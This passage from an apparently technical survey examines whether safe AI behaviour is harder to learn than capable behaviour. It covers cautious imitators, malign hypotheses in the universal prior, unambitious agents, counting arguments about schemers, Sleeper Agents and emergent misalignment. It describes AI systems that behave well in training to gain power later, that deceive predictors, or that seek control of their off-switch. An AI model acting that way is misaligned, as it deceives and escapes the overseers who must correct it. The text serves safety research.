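|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experiment shows that an agent can redirect a predictor to a simple behaviour for a mostly one-off penalty. It does not test step 1 of the proof, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. The harm was also slight, and the experiment covered only six trained agents and one kind of chat.

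### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator without this weakness. It starts with a prior over policies that the demonstrator might have, and it updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the candidate policies by posterior probability. Keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
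2. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any of these leading candidates gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has three models of the pump's operator. The first has a posterior probability of 0.90 and assigns the high setting a probability of 0.6. The second has a posterior of 0.09 and assigns the high setting 0.5. The third has a posterior of 0.01 and assigns it 0. With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps only the first two models. It uses the high setting with probability 0.5, uses the low setting with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three, so it never uses the high setting on its own and asks with probability 0.6.

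If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight w, it stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays within b bits of the imitator is then also within b bits of the demonstrator. An ordinary Bayesian predictor could not guarantee this. In the example with α = 0.005, the high setting has infinite divergence, so the agent would have to ask.

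The number of questions also falls over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This sum is finite, so θ has to shrink towards zero. But the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 5 × 10^15, so the imitator could ask at each of the first few quadrillion steps without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved. As with the pessimistic agent, it usually helps if the demonstrator chooses the first N actions.

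Their small simulation needed far fewer questions than the theorem's bound. An imitator took over from a travel agent who picks four yes-or-no features of restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the travel agent to choose from. Across 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions over 32,768 steps. A client needed a recommendation on about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question for roughly 4% of recommendations. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly came from the wrong distribution, and none did. If the models start out equally likely, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50 questions.

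Another theorem limits the chance that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. This limit is also weak. With the same w and α as before, over 1,000 steps, it rules out an event only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about 10^(−7,000,000), so in practice it covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends this imitator as the policy to stay close to. The fix replaces an average with a minimum, so the hypotheses and their weights can stay the same. This fits Kosoy's view that safety need not change the prior. But α has to be well below w, so whoever sets it must estimate how much weight the prior gives the truth. There is also no practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues mention using several separately trained models as the leading candidates, but are reluctant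 to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

### Hypotheses with agents inside them

In the theorem about imitation, harmful variants arise by construction and the agent picks one out for its reward. Christiano has argued that the universal prior also contains hypotheses that predict well and then err on purpose. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces the argument to a blog post from 2016. It runs roughly like this:

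1. The universal prior includes every program, and some very short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu's example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules that can lead to very rich patterns.
2. Intelligent beings with preferences evolve in some of these universes.
3. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make predictions, and that a simple rule for reading data out of their universe would count as one of the hypotheses.
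4. They arrange for their universe to display, in a place that such a rule would read, the same data that this other person is observing.
5. At a moment that matters to them, they display something false, and the person acts on it.

The beings need to predict the real data correctly until step 5, so their hypothesis keeps its weight. It may even start with more weight than the truth. An honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out one particular stream of data, such as the output of a certain camera, from everything that happens in the universe. The beings can instead choose a place that is easy to describe, and they can restrict themselves to streams that someone uses for important decisions. In invented numbers:

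| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 300 bits | 320 bits |
| Where to read the data | 200 bits | 40 bits |
| Which stream the beings copy | none | 100 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 460 bits |

The malign hypothesis would start with 2^40, or about a trillion, times the weight of the honest one.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* quotes a text by Christiano that describes how the beings might choose their targets. The beings could sample civilisations at random, find the inputs to which those civilisations apply the universal prior, and favour the inputs they would gain most from corrupting.

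One objection is that the beings do not know which part of their universe any hypothesis reads. Their guesses can therefore be no better than the prior's own distribution, so they should not gain an advantage over hypotheses in which the data simply appear. The reply is that they can pick the places that are easiest to control instead of guessing at random, and that the same effort may serve for many targets.

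Beings inside a program also cannot calculate the universal prior exactly. They would have to guess which universal computer and which computable approximation someone else uses; *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) mentions such approximations. This makes their task harder but not clearly impossible, since they might reason about the prior in general terms, much as people do.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* explains the danger without the details of the Solomonoff prior. An AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose creators reward certain decisions, while people have good reason to think that they are not in one. In the paper's story, an advisory AI hands a planet to aliens because it reaches this conclusion. A destitute farmer there asks why anyone who only wanted to influence an AI would simulate the farmer's life in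 such detail.

*Formal inner alignment prospectus* gives a different diagnosis, in which the trouble comes from the question people ask a predictor, so a better prior would not remove it. If they ask what a hostile "Dr Nefarious" will do, an incorrect answer is useless, but a correct one gives him some influence over them, because he can choose his actions with their question in mind.

### How delegation exposes such a hypothesis

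Kosoy told Shah that delegation deals with malign hypotheses. When such a hypothesis departs from the truth, the agent's hypotheses disagree about an action that could be ruinous, so the agent delegates. The overseer's choice is then evidence against the malign hypothesis.

In the pump example, suppose a malign hypothesis M agrees with the truth for a year. Then, on a day when the high setting would burst the main, M predicts that this setting is safe and that the overseer would use it. Under the true hypothesis, the overseer would never use the high setting that day. Kosoy's algorithm delegates to the overseer as long as the true hypothesis survives, and M loses weight each time the overseer chooses the low setting.

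The number of questions the imitator has to ask depends on how many malign hypotheses there are. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that presents the asking imitator, Christiano describes a bad case with 1,000 decisions and 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of them true. On one decision, all 999 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The imitator has to ask every time, because the hypothesis that disagrees could be the true one. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and Christiano guesses that w would be below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a real person.

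Cohen replies that the early observations would rule out wrong hypotheses in large groups, not one at a time. After that, the number of questions should depend on the ratio of malign hypotheses to true ones. Kosoy sketches a scheme with this property for two possible answers and hypotheses that make definite predictions. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε:

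1. Discard every hypothesis with a weight below δ.
2. Add up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each answer, leaving out any that observations have refuted.
3. If one answer leads by more than ε, or no remaining hypothesis predicts the other, give that answer. Otherwise ask.

If one answer leads by more than ε, the honest hypotheses alone would also favour it. Each question at first removes about half of the remaining weight, and later removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, which is 17 if ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%.

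Christiano accepts that this settles the matter for people who act predictably, but thinks ε/δ could quite possibly be 2^100 or more. At 2^100, the scheme would need about 10^30 questions. If a complete model takes a trillion bits, an advantage of 100 bits is only 0.00000001% of its length.

Cohen expects the truth to be simpler than a malign hypothesis, because the malign hypothesis has to compute both the right prediction and when to depart from it. Christiano answers that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Cohen also points out that one question is enough to interrupt a single malign hypothesis, however large its weight. But Christiano notes that if one malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, padding it with useless bits produces about 2^100 others that are still shorter than the truth.

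A ratio that high would also defeat Kosoy's algorithm. While the malign hypotheses and the truth agreed on the data, the truth would have only about 2^(−100) of the total weight, so the agent would have discarded it long before it was needed. Kosoy's reply to Shah therefore depends on the prior weights. A designer has to ensure that the prior does not favour malign hypotheses by a large factor, even if the prior predicts well.

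### Giving honest descriptions more room

Kosoy first thought that a very large ratio would mean that people really do live in a malign simulation, in which case AI safety would hardly matter, but later withdrew this claim. The simulation can explain unusually well why the AI is at a point worth attacking, which shortens the *bridge rule*, the part of a hypothesis that connects events in the universe to the AI's observations.

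Kosoy's proposed fix changes the prior. The laws of the universe are still drawn from the universal prior, but the bridge rule is drawn at random from a class of simple machines, each with a fixed and typically large number of internal states. The new prior therefore doesn't penalise the honest hypothesis for having a complicated bridge rule, as long as the rule is easy to compute.

Christiano had considered something similar and worried that, in a universe that performs every possible computation, the simple bridge rule could pick out whichever computation the attacker wanted. Kosoy answers that picking out a program of n bits requires one particular machine, whose chance of appearing among m random states is about m^(−n). For 100 bits and 1,000 states, that chance is 10^(−300), far below the roughly 10^(−30) that the program would have had in the universal prior.

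They still disagree about how precise the repair has to be. Christiano fears an attacker could exploit any remaining mistake in the prior, and would rather have an AI that can notice whatever the attacker has noticed. Kosoy thinks most mistakes would do little harm. A flawed prior favours universes that share its flaw, but the beings who evolve there would tend to share it too, and would target universes like their own.

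Kosoy proposes the new prior for safety and describes it as another simplicity prior that differs from the original by only a constant factor. Kosoy adds that the danger also came from a constant factor. A designer who measured only average accuracy might never see the need for the new prior, because malign hypotheses are accurate almost all the time.

### A penalty on memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter depart further from a prior chosen for prediction. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, the operator types replies and rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward. Power over the outside world is useless to it because the episode ends before it can affect anything outside.

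The agent has to learn how its reward works. Under one hypothesis, the reward is the number that the operator types. Under another, it is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer, which somebody outside could change later. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. If the agent believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that tampers with the cell.

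The designers separate them through the prior. Each hypothesis is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis in which events outside affect the current reward has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. Needing 100 extra cells reduces the weight by a factor of about 38,000 if β = 0.9, and about 10^30 if β = 0.5.

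Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with *benign* hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A hypothesis is benign if its reward does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The agent also eventually gets at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place, and the mentor has to step in less and less.

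The proof relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. This is plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. The evidence for it is thin and comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning where, among the better entries, programs for larger environments used more memory. The approach also still needs realizability.

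A small β also slows learning. If the true hypothesis uses 500 more cells than some crude but benign one and β = 0.5, the agent needs about 500 bits of evidence before it prefers the true one. The safety result holds only in the limit, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, gives only informal arguments about the period before the agent is almost certainly unambitious.

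A merely capable agent would not need this prior, because prediction alone gives no reason to penalise memory use during an episode more than memory use between episodes. The same hypotheses remain available, though, and much of the safety comes from the sealed room. An agent that acts directly on the outside world could not use this penalty, because it needs to model how its actions affect that world.

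### When building the prior takes an agent

All these repairs assume that somebody can write down or at least describe the prior before the system starts acting. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questions this in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. An algorithm that only updates the probabilities of listed hypotheses has no aims of its own, and Byrnes grants that it may be safe. But he expects it to remain far below human ability, because a very capable system has to invent new concepts.

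Byrnes compares inventing concepts to playing a video game. A thinker can make many possible moves, such as trying an analogy or testing whether a pattern generalises, but often learns only much later whether a move was good, and has to learn from experience which kinds work. A system that helps someone design microscopes might notice a link between lenses and an area of mathematics, decide to study that area and reread a linear algebra textbook. It would need to set itself goals, plan, and learn which of its own thoughts are productive. Byrnes argues that, by default, such a system might work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it understand the subject.

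On this view, the danger appears while the system is still building its prior, and a theorem about using the prior safely applies only after that. It may also be impossible to prove a regret bound first and infer safety from it. If a learner performs well only when it has a feature that keeps its aims from drifting, any valid proof that it performs well has to take that feature into account.

Kosoy agrees that capable systems need something like this, and describes a setting called Turing reinforcement learning as an attempt to formalise it. But Kosoy denies assuming any particular kind of algorithm, since a regret bound is a standard that an algorithm should meet however it works inside. Kosoy also disputes that the Bayesian picture leaves out systems with the wrong aims, since these appear in it as malign hypotheses.

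Kosoy compares regret bounds to security proofs in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack within the model's assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of. Similarly, a regret bound would rule out any failure that causes a large enough loss of reward, whatever its source.

The analogy is a good answer for harm done through the system's official actions. It is weaker for harm done while the system is thinking, such as breaking into the operating system it runs on, because an ordinary regret bound doesn't cover such harm. Kosoy treats this as a separate problem, and one proposed defence is to run the system under a form of encryption that allows computation on data without revealing them. Byrnes's argument also applies to anyone who wants a very capable system, since they too would have to build its prior by such a process. If he is right, a designer who wants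 safety and one who wants only capability might want nearly the same prior, but the designer who wants safety could not use every method of obtaining it.

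## Whether safe hypotheses are fewer than capable ones

Shah's original doubt came from expecting the prior in a real system to contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both safe and capable. For policies this is true by definition, because the safe and capable ones are a subset of the capable ones. For hypotheses about the world the reverse can be true, since a cautious agent may need ruinous variants that a merely capable agent could drop. Even where there are fewer safe hypotheses, it does not follow that safe behaviour is harder to learn.

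### A smaller class is no harder to learn

When the pump's gauge shows whole numbers from 1 to 7, the eight threshold policies have a Littlestone dimension of 3, so an opponent can force three mistakes. Suppose all eight policies fill the tank well enough, but the high setting bursts the main at any reading above 3, so only four of them are safe. A learner that considers only those four can avoid making more than two mistakes, because they have a Littlestone dimension of 2.

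The same holds for any class of policies. The full class can produce every combination of actions that a subset can, so the subset never has a larger VC or Littlestone dimension. If someone could write down the class of safe and capable policies, an agent would need no more data to learn within it than within the larger class.

The set of safe policies is hard to specify. The pump's designer knows the bursting pressure, so she can delete the four unsafe policies. Nobody has a comparable test for a system that runs a company or answers any question people ask. Even with a test, checking every candidate could take a lot of computation.

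The weight of policies also matters more than their number. A million unsafe policies with a weight of one in a billion each together hold a thousandth of the total weight, while a single safe policy with a weight of one in a hundred holds ten times as much. With the universal prior, counting does not make sense, because there are infinitely many programs of both kinds. Shah's claim therefore needs to be restated as the claim that safe policies hold only a small share of the weight on capable ones.

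### What a thousandth of the weight costs

Suppose that share is one thousandth, so the odds against a safe policy are 999 to 1. An observation supplies one bit of evidence if it is twice as likely under the safe policies as under the unsafe ones, and each bit halves the odds.

| Bits of evidence for the safe policies | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% |
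| 15 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

Ten bits is very little. A page of text contains about 3,000 bits, at 10 bits a word.

How much a lower weight w on the right policy weakens a theorem depends on the form of its bound. If the bound grows with ln(1/w), reducing w by a factor of 1,000 adds about 7 to ln(1/w), taking it from about 14 to about 21 for a policy that had a weight of one in a million. If the bound is proportional to 1/w, it becomes 1,000 times weaker. The effect is larger still for the asking imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, because its threshold α has to stay well below w. Reducing both α and w by a factor of 1,000 raises the theorem's bound on the number of questions the imitator asks by a factor of a trillion.

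All this assumes that the evidence distinguishes safe policies from unsafe ones. Suppose every training example comes from a pressure below 5 bar, and the two kinds of policy differ only above 6 bar, where the high setting bursts the main. The examples may rule out every incapable policy, but they provide no evidence about safety, so the odds stay at 999 to 1. Shah's worry is strongest here, since nothing the agent learns about doing its job well will change those odds.

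A query to the overseer can supply the missing bits if it comes from a situation where safe and unsafe policies tend to choose differently. Suppose someone asks at 6.5 bar, and the overseer chooses the low setting. If every unsafe policy would certainly have used the high setting there, this one answer rules them all out. If each would have chosen low half the time, the answer supplies one bit, so 10 such answers make safe and unsafe policies equally likely, and 17 bring the safe share above 99%.

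The answers help much less if the unsafe policies fail in different places, as in Christiano's bad case for the asking imitator. If 999 unsafe policies each have the same weight as the one safe policy, and each query refutes at most one of them, the safe policy has at most 0.2% of the weight after 500 queries.

Kosoy's agent can tell that it should ask when its hypotheses disagree. The developers of a trained network have to guess which situations matter and test the network on them during training. A policy that behaves well whenever it might be in training would pass all of these tests.

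### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on this last possibility, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a system a *schemer*. A schemer earns high reward in training because it expects this to give it or other AI systems power later, which could serve some goal of its own. Carlsmith gives a counting argument for expecting training to produce a schemer. Training here means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to improve its score.

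1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, or reward itself, or something closely tied to one of them.
2. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, because any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-reward systems are schemers.
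4. So, other things being equal, SGD should be expected to produce a schemer.

This is narrower than Shah's claim, which covers every kind of unsafe behaviour. A system trained to seek gold coins might, without any scheming, learn to seek round gold objects instead. If coins were the only such objects in its training, both goals would have produced the same behaviour there.

Carlsmith does not accept the step from 3 to 4 as stated, because SGD may favour one kind of system over another. Similarly, Bob may go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability until someone finds a reason training would avoid it.

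### The same argument predicts that networks cannot generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by the same reasoning SGD should produce a network that memorises.

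One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions correctly answer all 992. Almost none of these functions do well on the other problems, but the network still learned to add numbers it had not seen.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that showed this. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and obtained networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new inputs. Many had parameters close to those of a network found by ordinary SGD that was right on 98.5% of new inputs. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more functions.

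Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Counting goals, behaviours or parameter settings can likewise give different answers about AI systems.

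They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what SGD produces, but it doesn't establish such a low figure, because a better method could still give scheming a higher probability.

### Counting parameter settings instead

Some defenders of the counting argument say they never meant to count functions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, holds that the count should cover programs or parameter settings, and that it then predicts generalisation correctly.

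Suppose 100 bits determine everything a network does. A general rule for addition uses 20 of them and the other 80 make no difference, so 2^80 settings implement the rule. Memorising the training examples uses 60 bits, and the other 40 determine the answers to all other problems. That gives 2^40 settings that memorise, about a trillionth as many as implement the general rule. More settings implement a simple function because it leaves more bits free, which is also why a simplicity prior gives it more weight.

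Byrnes applies the same reasoning to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A program that pursues one particular goal needs bits to specify it, while a program that takes its goal from whatever bits are already present needs none. If the second program is a capable schemer, it behaves well in training whatever its goal turns out to be.

Suppose, for illustration, that the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, and that the extra planning that makes a schemer act as if it had that goal takes 30. Then about 1,000 (2^10) times as many settings produce honest systems as produce schemers. If the planning takes only 10 bits, about 1,000 times as many settings produce schemers. The conclusion depends on the difference between these two quantities, and nobody has measured either.

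A schemer's planning and an honest agent's goal may both add little complexity. Byrnes argues that a very capable system must be good at long-term planning anyway, so the planning may add few bits. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast programs. Carlsmith argues that the intended goal also adds little. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and there are at least 10,000 of them, then each takes up at most a millionth of the model. Every capable system will have these concepts in its model of the world, so the only added complexity is in pointing to one. Kosoy made much the same argument about modelling the overseer. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith adds that the extra reasoning involved in scheming seems to matter more than any advantage from a simpler goal.

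Carlsmith also disputes how much the parody proves. If Bob's town has many more cinemas than golf courses and Bob played golf, counting gave the wrong answer about his afternoon, but that is little evidence about where he had dinner. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise supports a conclusion about schemers only if one can name the property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it.

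Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. This would count against schemers, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could now escape. Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after seeing the sign, so whether anything changes depends on whether one describes its behaviour or its goal.

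*Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training removes deception that a language model already has. Hubinger and others trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. Hubinger reports that the deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models and persisted in large ones. Another researcher objected that the team had trained this behaviour in deliberately, so the result may not carry over to deception that arises by itself as a means to some other goal. Either way, the experiment doesn't measure how much weight such behaviour has to begin with.

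Hubinger would willingly count actual parameter settings but does not think anyone understands them well enough to do it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, basically agreed. Belrose replied that the correct version of the argument would weight the settings by the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters, and that it would then no longer be a counting argument.

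A commenter on the essay cites an encouraging result from CoinRun, the video game in which agents ran to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agents go for it. A vast number of strange rules also fit those altered episodes, but "go to the coin" is simpler than nearly all of them. The developers still had to know to vary the coin's position.

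### Measuring the bias towards simple functions

Researchers can measure the implicit prior of small networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) defines the prior weight P(f) of a function f as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f. This is f's share of the parameter space, weighted by the probability of drawing parameters from each region.

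Their main network had 10 layers and learned functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. They drew 100 million random sets of parameters and estimated the description length K of each resulting function with a standard compression method. For ordinary settings, the probability P(f) of drawing a function f fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K, so these cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a simple function or a complex one.

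Drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution weakened the bias without changing the architecture. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex ones.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among these at random did no better than guessing. The network with the strong bias did much better than the one with the weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Across 1,000 random starting points for each target, Bayes' rule with the measured prior predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They found the same pattern in how well larger networks recognised images, though they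 couldn't calculate the full posterior there.

Their paper also cites a bound that makes the role of weight explicit. If P(S) is the share of parameter space that fits all m training examples, the error rate on new examples is at most about

ln(1/P(S)) / m.

For the learner that picks at random, P(S) is 2^(−64), and with m = 64 the formula gives 0.69, which guarantees nothing because it is worse than guessing. If P(S) were 2^(−20) and the same number of functions fit the data, the formula would give 0.22.

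These results count against Shah's doubt that an implicit prior would look anything like the universal prior, since the two look quite similar in this small system. Kosoy had predicted in the 2019 exchange that any reasonable algorithm would favour simpler hypotheses, and had mentioned early work on deep learning that suggested this.

These results are much weaker evidence about safety. The test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs, so the bound does not cover a network that meets a new kind of situation. A bias towards simple functions also does not favour safe ones in general. If the safe policy is "use the fastest setting, except above 6 bar" and no training example is above 6 bar, a prior that falls as 2^(−K) penalises the exception. If the exception takes 10 bits to describe, the safe policy starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the policy without it. Mingard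 and colleagues found that the strongly biased network's most common solution was typically simpler than the target, which suggests that networks drop exceptions of this sort.

A bias toward simplicity also penalises "behave well, except when nobody is watching", because that rule contains an exception. Whether the bias helps or harms safety depends on which behaviour needs the extra clause. Mingard and colleagues think that recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably depends on further biases from the training procedure, which their measurements of randomly drawn parameters do not capture.

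This random sampling method can't simply be applied to large language models. A hundred million draws reveal only functions that turn up more often than roughly once in a hundred million draws, and no realistic number of draws would produce a working language model. For large models, researchers have to infer the implicit prior from what training does.

### Narrow and broad solutions to the same data

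In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues took a language model that had already been trained for safety and trained it further on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have had similar results from training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

The training data fit at least two behaviours equally well: giving bad advice only about medicine, and giving bad advice about everything. Since the data don't distinguish between them, which one the model learns depends on its implicit prior, including everything it learned before the extra training. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad behaviour is easier to induce, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The prior may therefore favour the more harmful behaviour in this case.

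Li and colleagues found that the outcome is usually between the two. They trained six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. Before the training, they measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. Afterward, another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

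The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Without the harmful training it was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each network. The correlation did also appear in many other layers. The automatic scores correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.60.

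The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote requests for advice as code, or code as requests for advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

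These findings make it hard to simply count safe and unsafe solutions, because harmful training changed behaviour by degrees, and more strongly on prompts that the model represented as similar to the training data. Plaut's agents need a measure of similarity that tracks danger, but the measure a language model appears to have may not track danger at all. If safety training spreads in the same way, it would protect a model least in the situations least like its training. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they trained only on harmful data.

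They did test how stable the behaviour is on a single question. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a prompt barely changes its meaning, but across 200 such additions the average score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A good answer to one wording of a question is therefore weak evidence that the answer to another wording will be good, and a query to an overseer may provide fewer bits about a trained network than the pump example suggests.

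There is also no single "misaligned" feature that developers could remove. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it to 15.3%.

Developers can instead try to change the implicit prior during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares regularisation methods, which constrain what a network learns, on four harmful datasets. It measures how well each method prevents broad misalignment, whether the model still learns the narrow task, and whether the method interferes with learning harmless tasks. A developer who cared only about performance on the training task would have no reason to add such a constraint. UK AISI lists as an open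 problem the more general question of which optimisers and architectures do most to tilt a network towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

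## What a poor prior costs in safety and in reward

A prior may give the true hypothesis very little weight, or none, whether a designer writes the prior down or a training run produces it. How much this matters varies enormously between theorems. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight w of one in a million.

### How the bounds depend on the weight of the truth

Many bounds on lost reward grow only with ln(1/w), which is about 14 here. A Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Its total lifetime log loss can therefore exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w). Each time the agent gives an outcome half the probability that the true hypothesis does, it adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to this excess, so it can make an error of this size about 20 times.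 With a weight of one in a billion, it could do so about 30 times.

Twenty errors hardly matter when a program fills a tank thousands of times, unless one of them can burst the main. For Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the bound on the chance of failure is proportional to 1/w. A weight w of one in a million makes this bound a million times larger than a weight close to 1 does, unless the designer also moves the pessimism setting β a million times closer to 1.

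The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids this problem. Its safety condition depends on the number of bits needed to describe the dangerous event, not on w. Ebtekar and Cohen call the earlier safety bound looser for this reason. The table gives the factor that w contributes to each bound. The entry for Kosoy's theorem uses N equally weighted hypotheses, so w = 1/N.

| Bound | Form | w = one in a million | w = one in a billion |
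|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Handcuffs, chance of causing a simple new event first | none | 1 | 1 |
| Golden Handcuffs, number of safety deferrals | ln(1/w) | 14 | 21 |
| Posterior sampling without traps, regret | (1/w)^0.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Pessimistic agent, chance of failure | 1/w | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Kosoy's algorithm, worst-case regret | N^1.5 × (ln N)^0.25 | 2 billion | 7 × 10^13 |
| Asking imitator, number of questions | 1/w^4 | 10^24 | 10^36 |

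The third row shows that regret doesn't always grow with the logarithm. An agent that acts on hypotheses drawn from its posterior rarely draws one with a tiny weight, so it rarely tries the action that would provide evidence for that hypothesis. The Golden Handcuffs agent lets its overseers explore on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent believes.

These are upper bounds, so the table compares what the theorems guarantee, not how the agents would perform. Still, a designer who is unsure of the prior has a strong reason to prefer a condition that doesn't depend on w. If the world takes 1,000 bits to describe and the danger takes 20, the pessimistic agent's bound depends on both descriptions and comes to about 2^1,020, while the Golden Handcuffs agent's penalty L only has to be large enough to account for the 20 bits and a constant. The drawback is a weaker guarantee on reward, because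 most of the bound on lost reward grows as L².

### A veto for plausible theories

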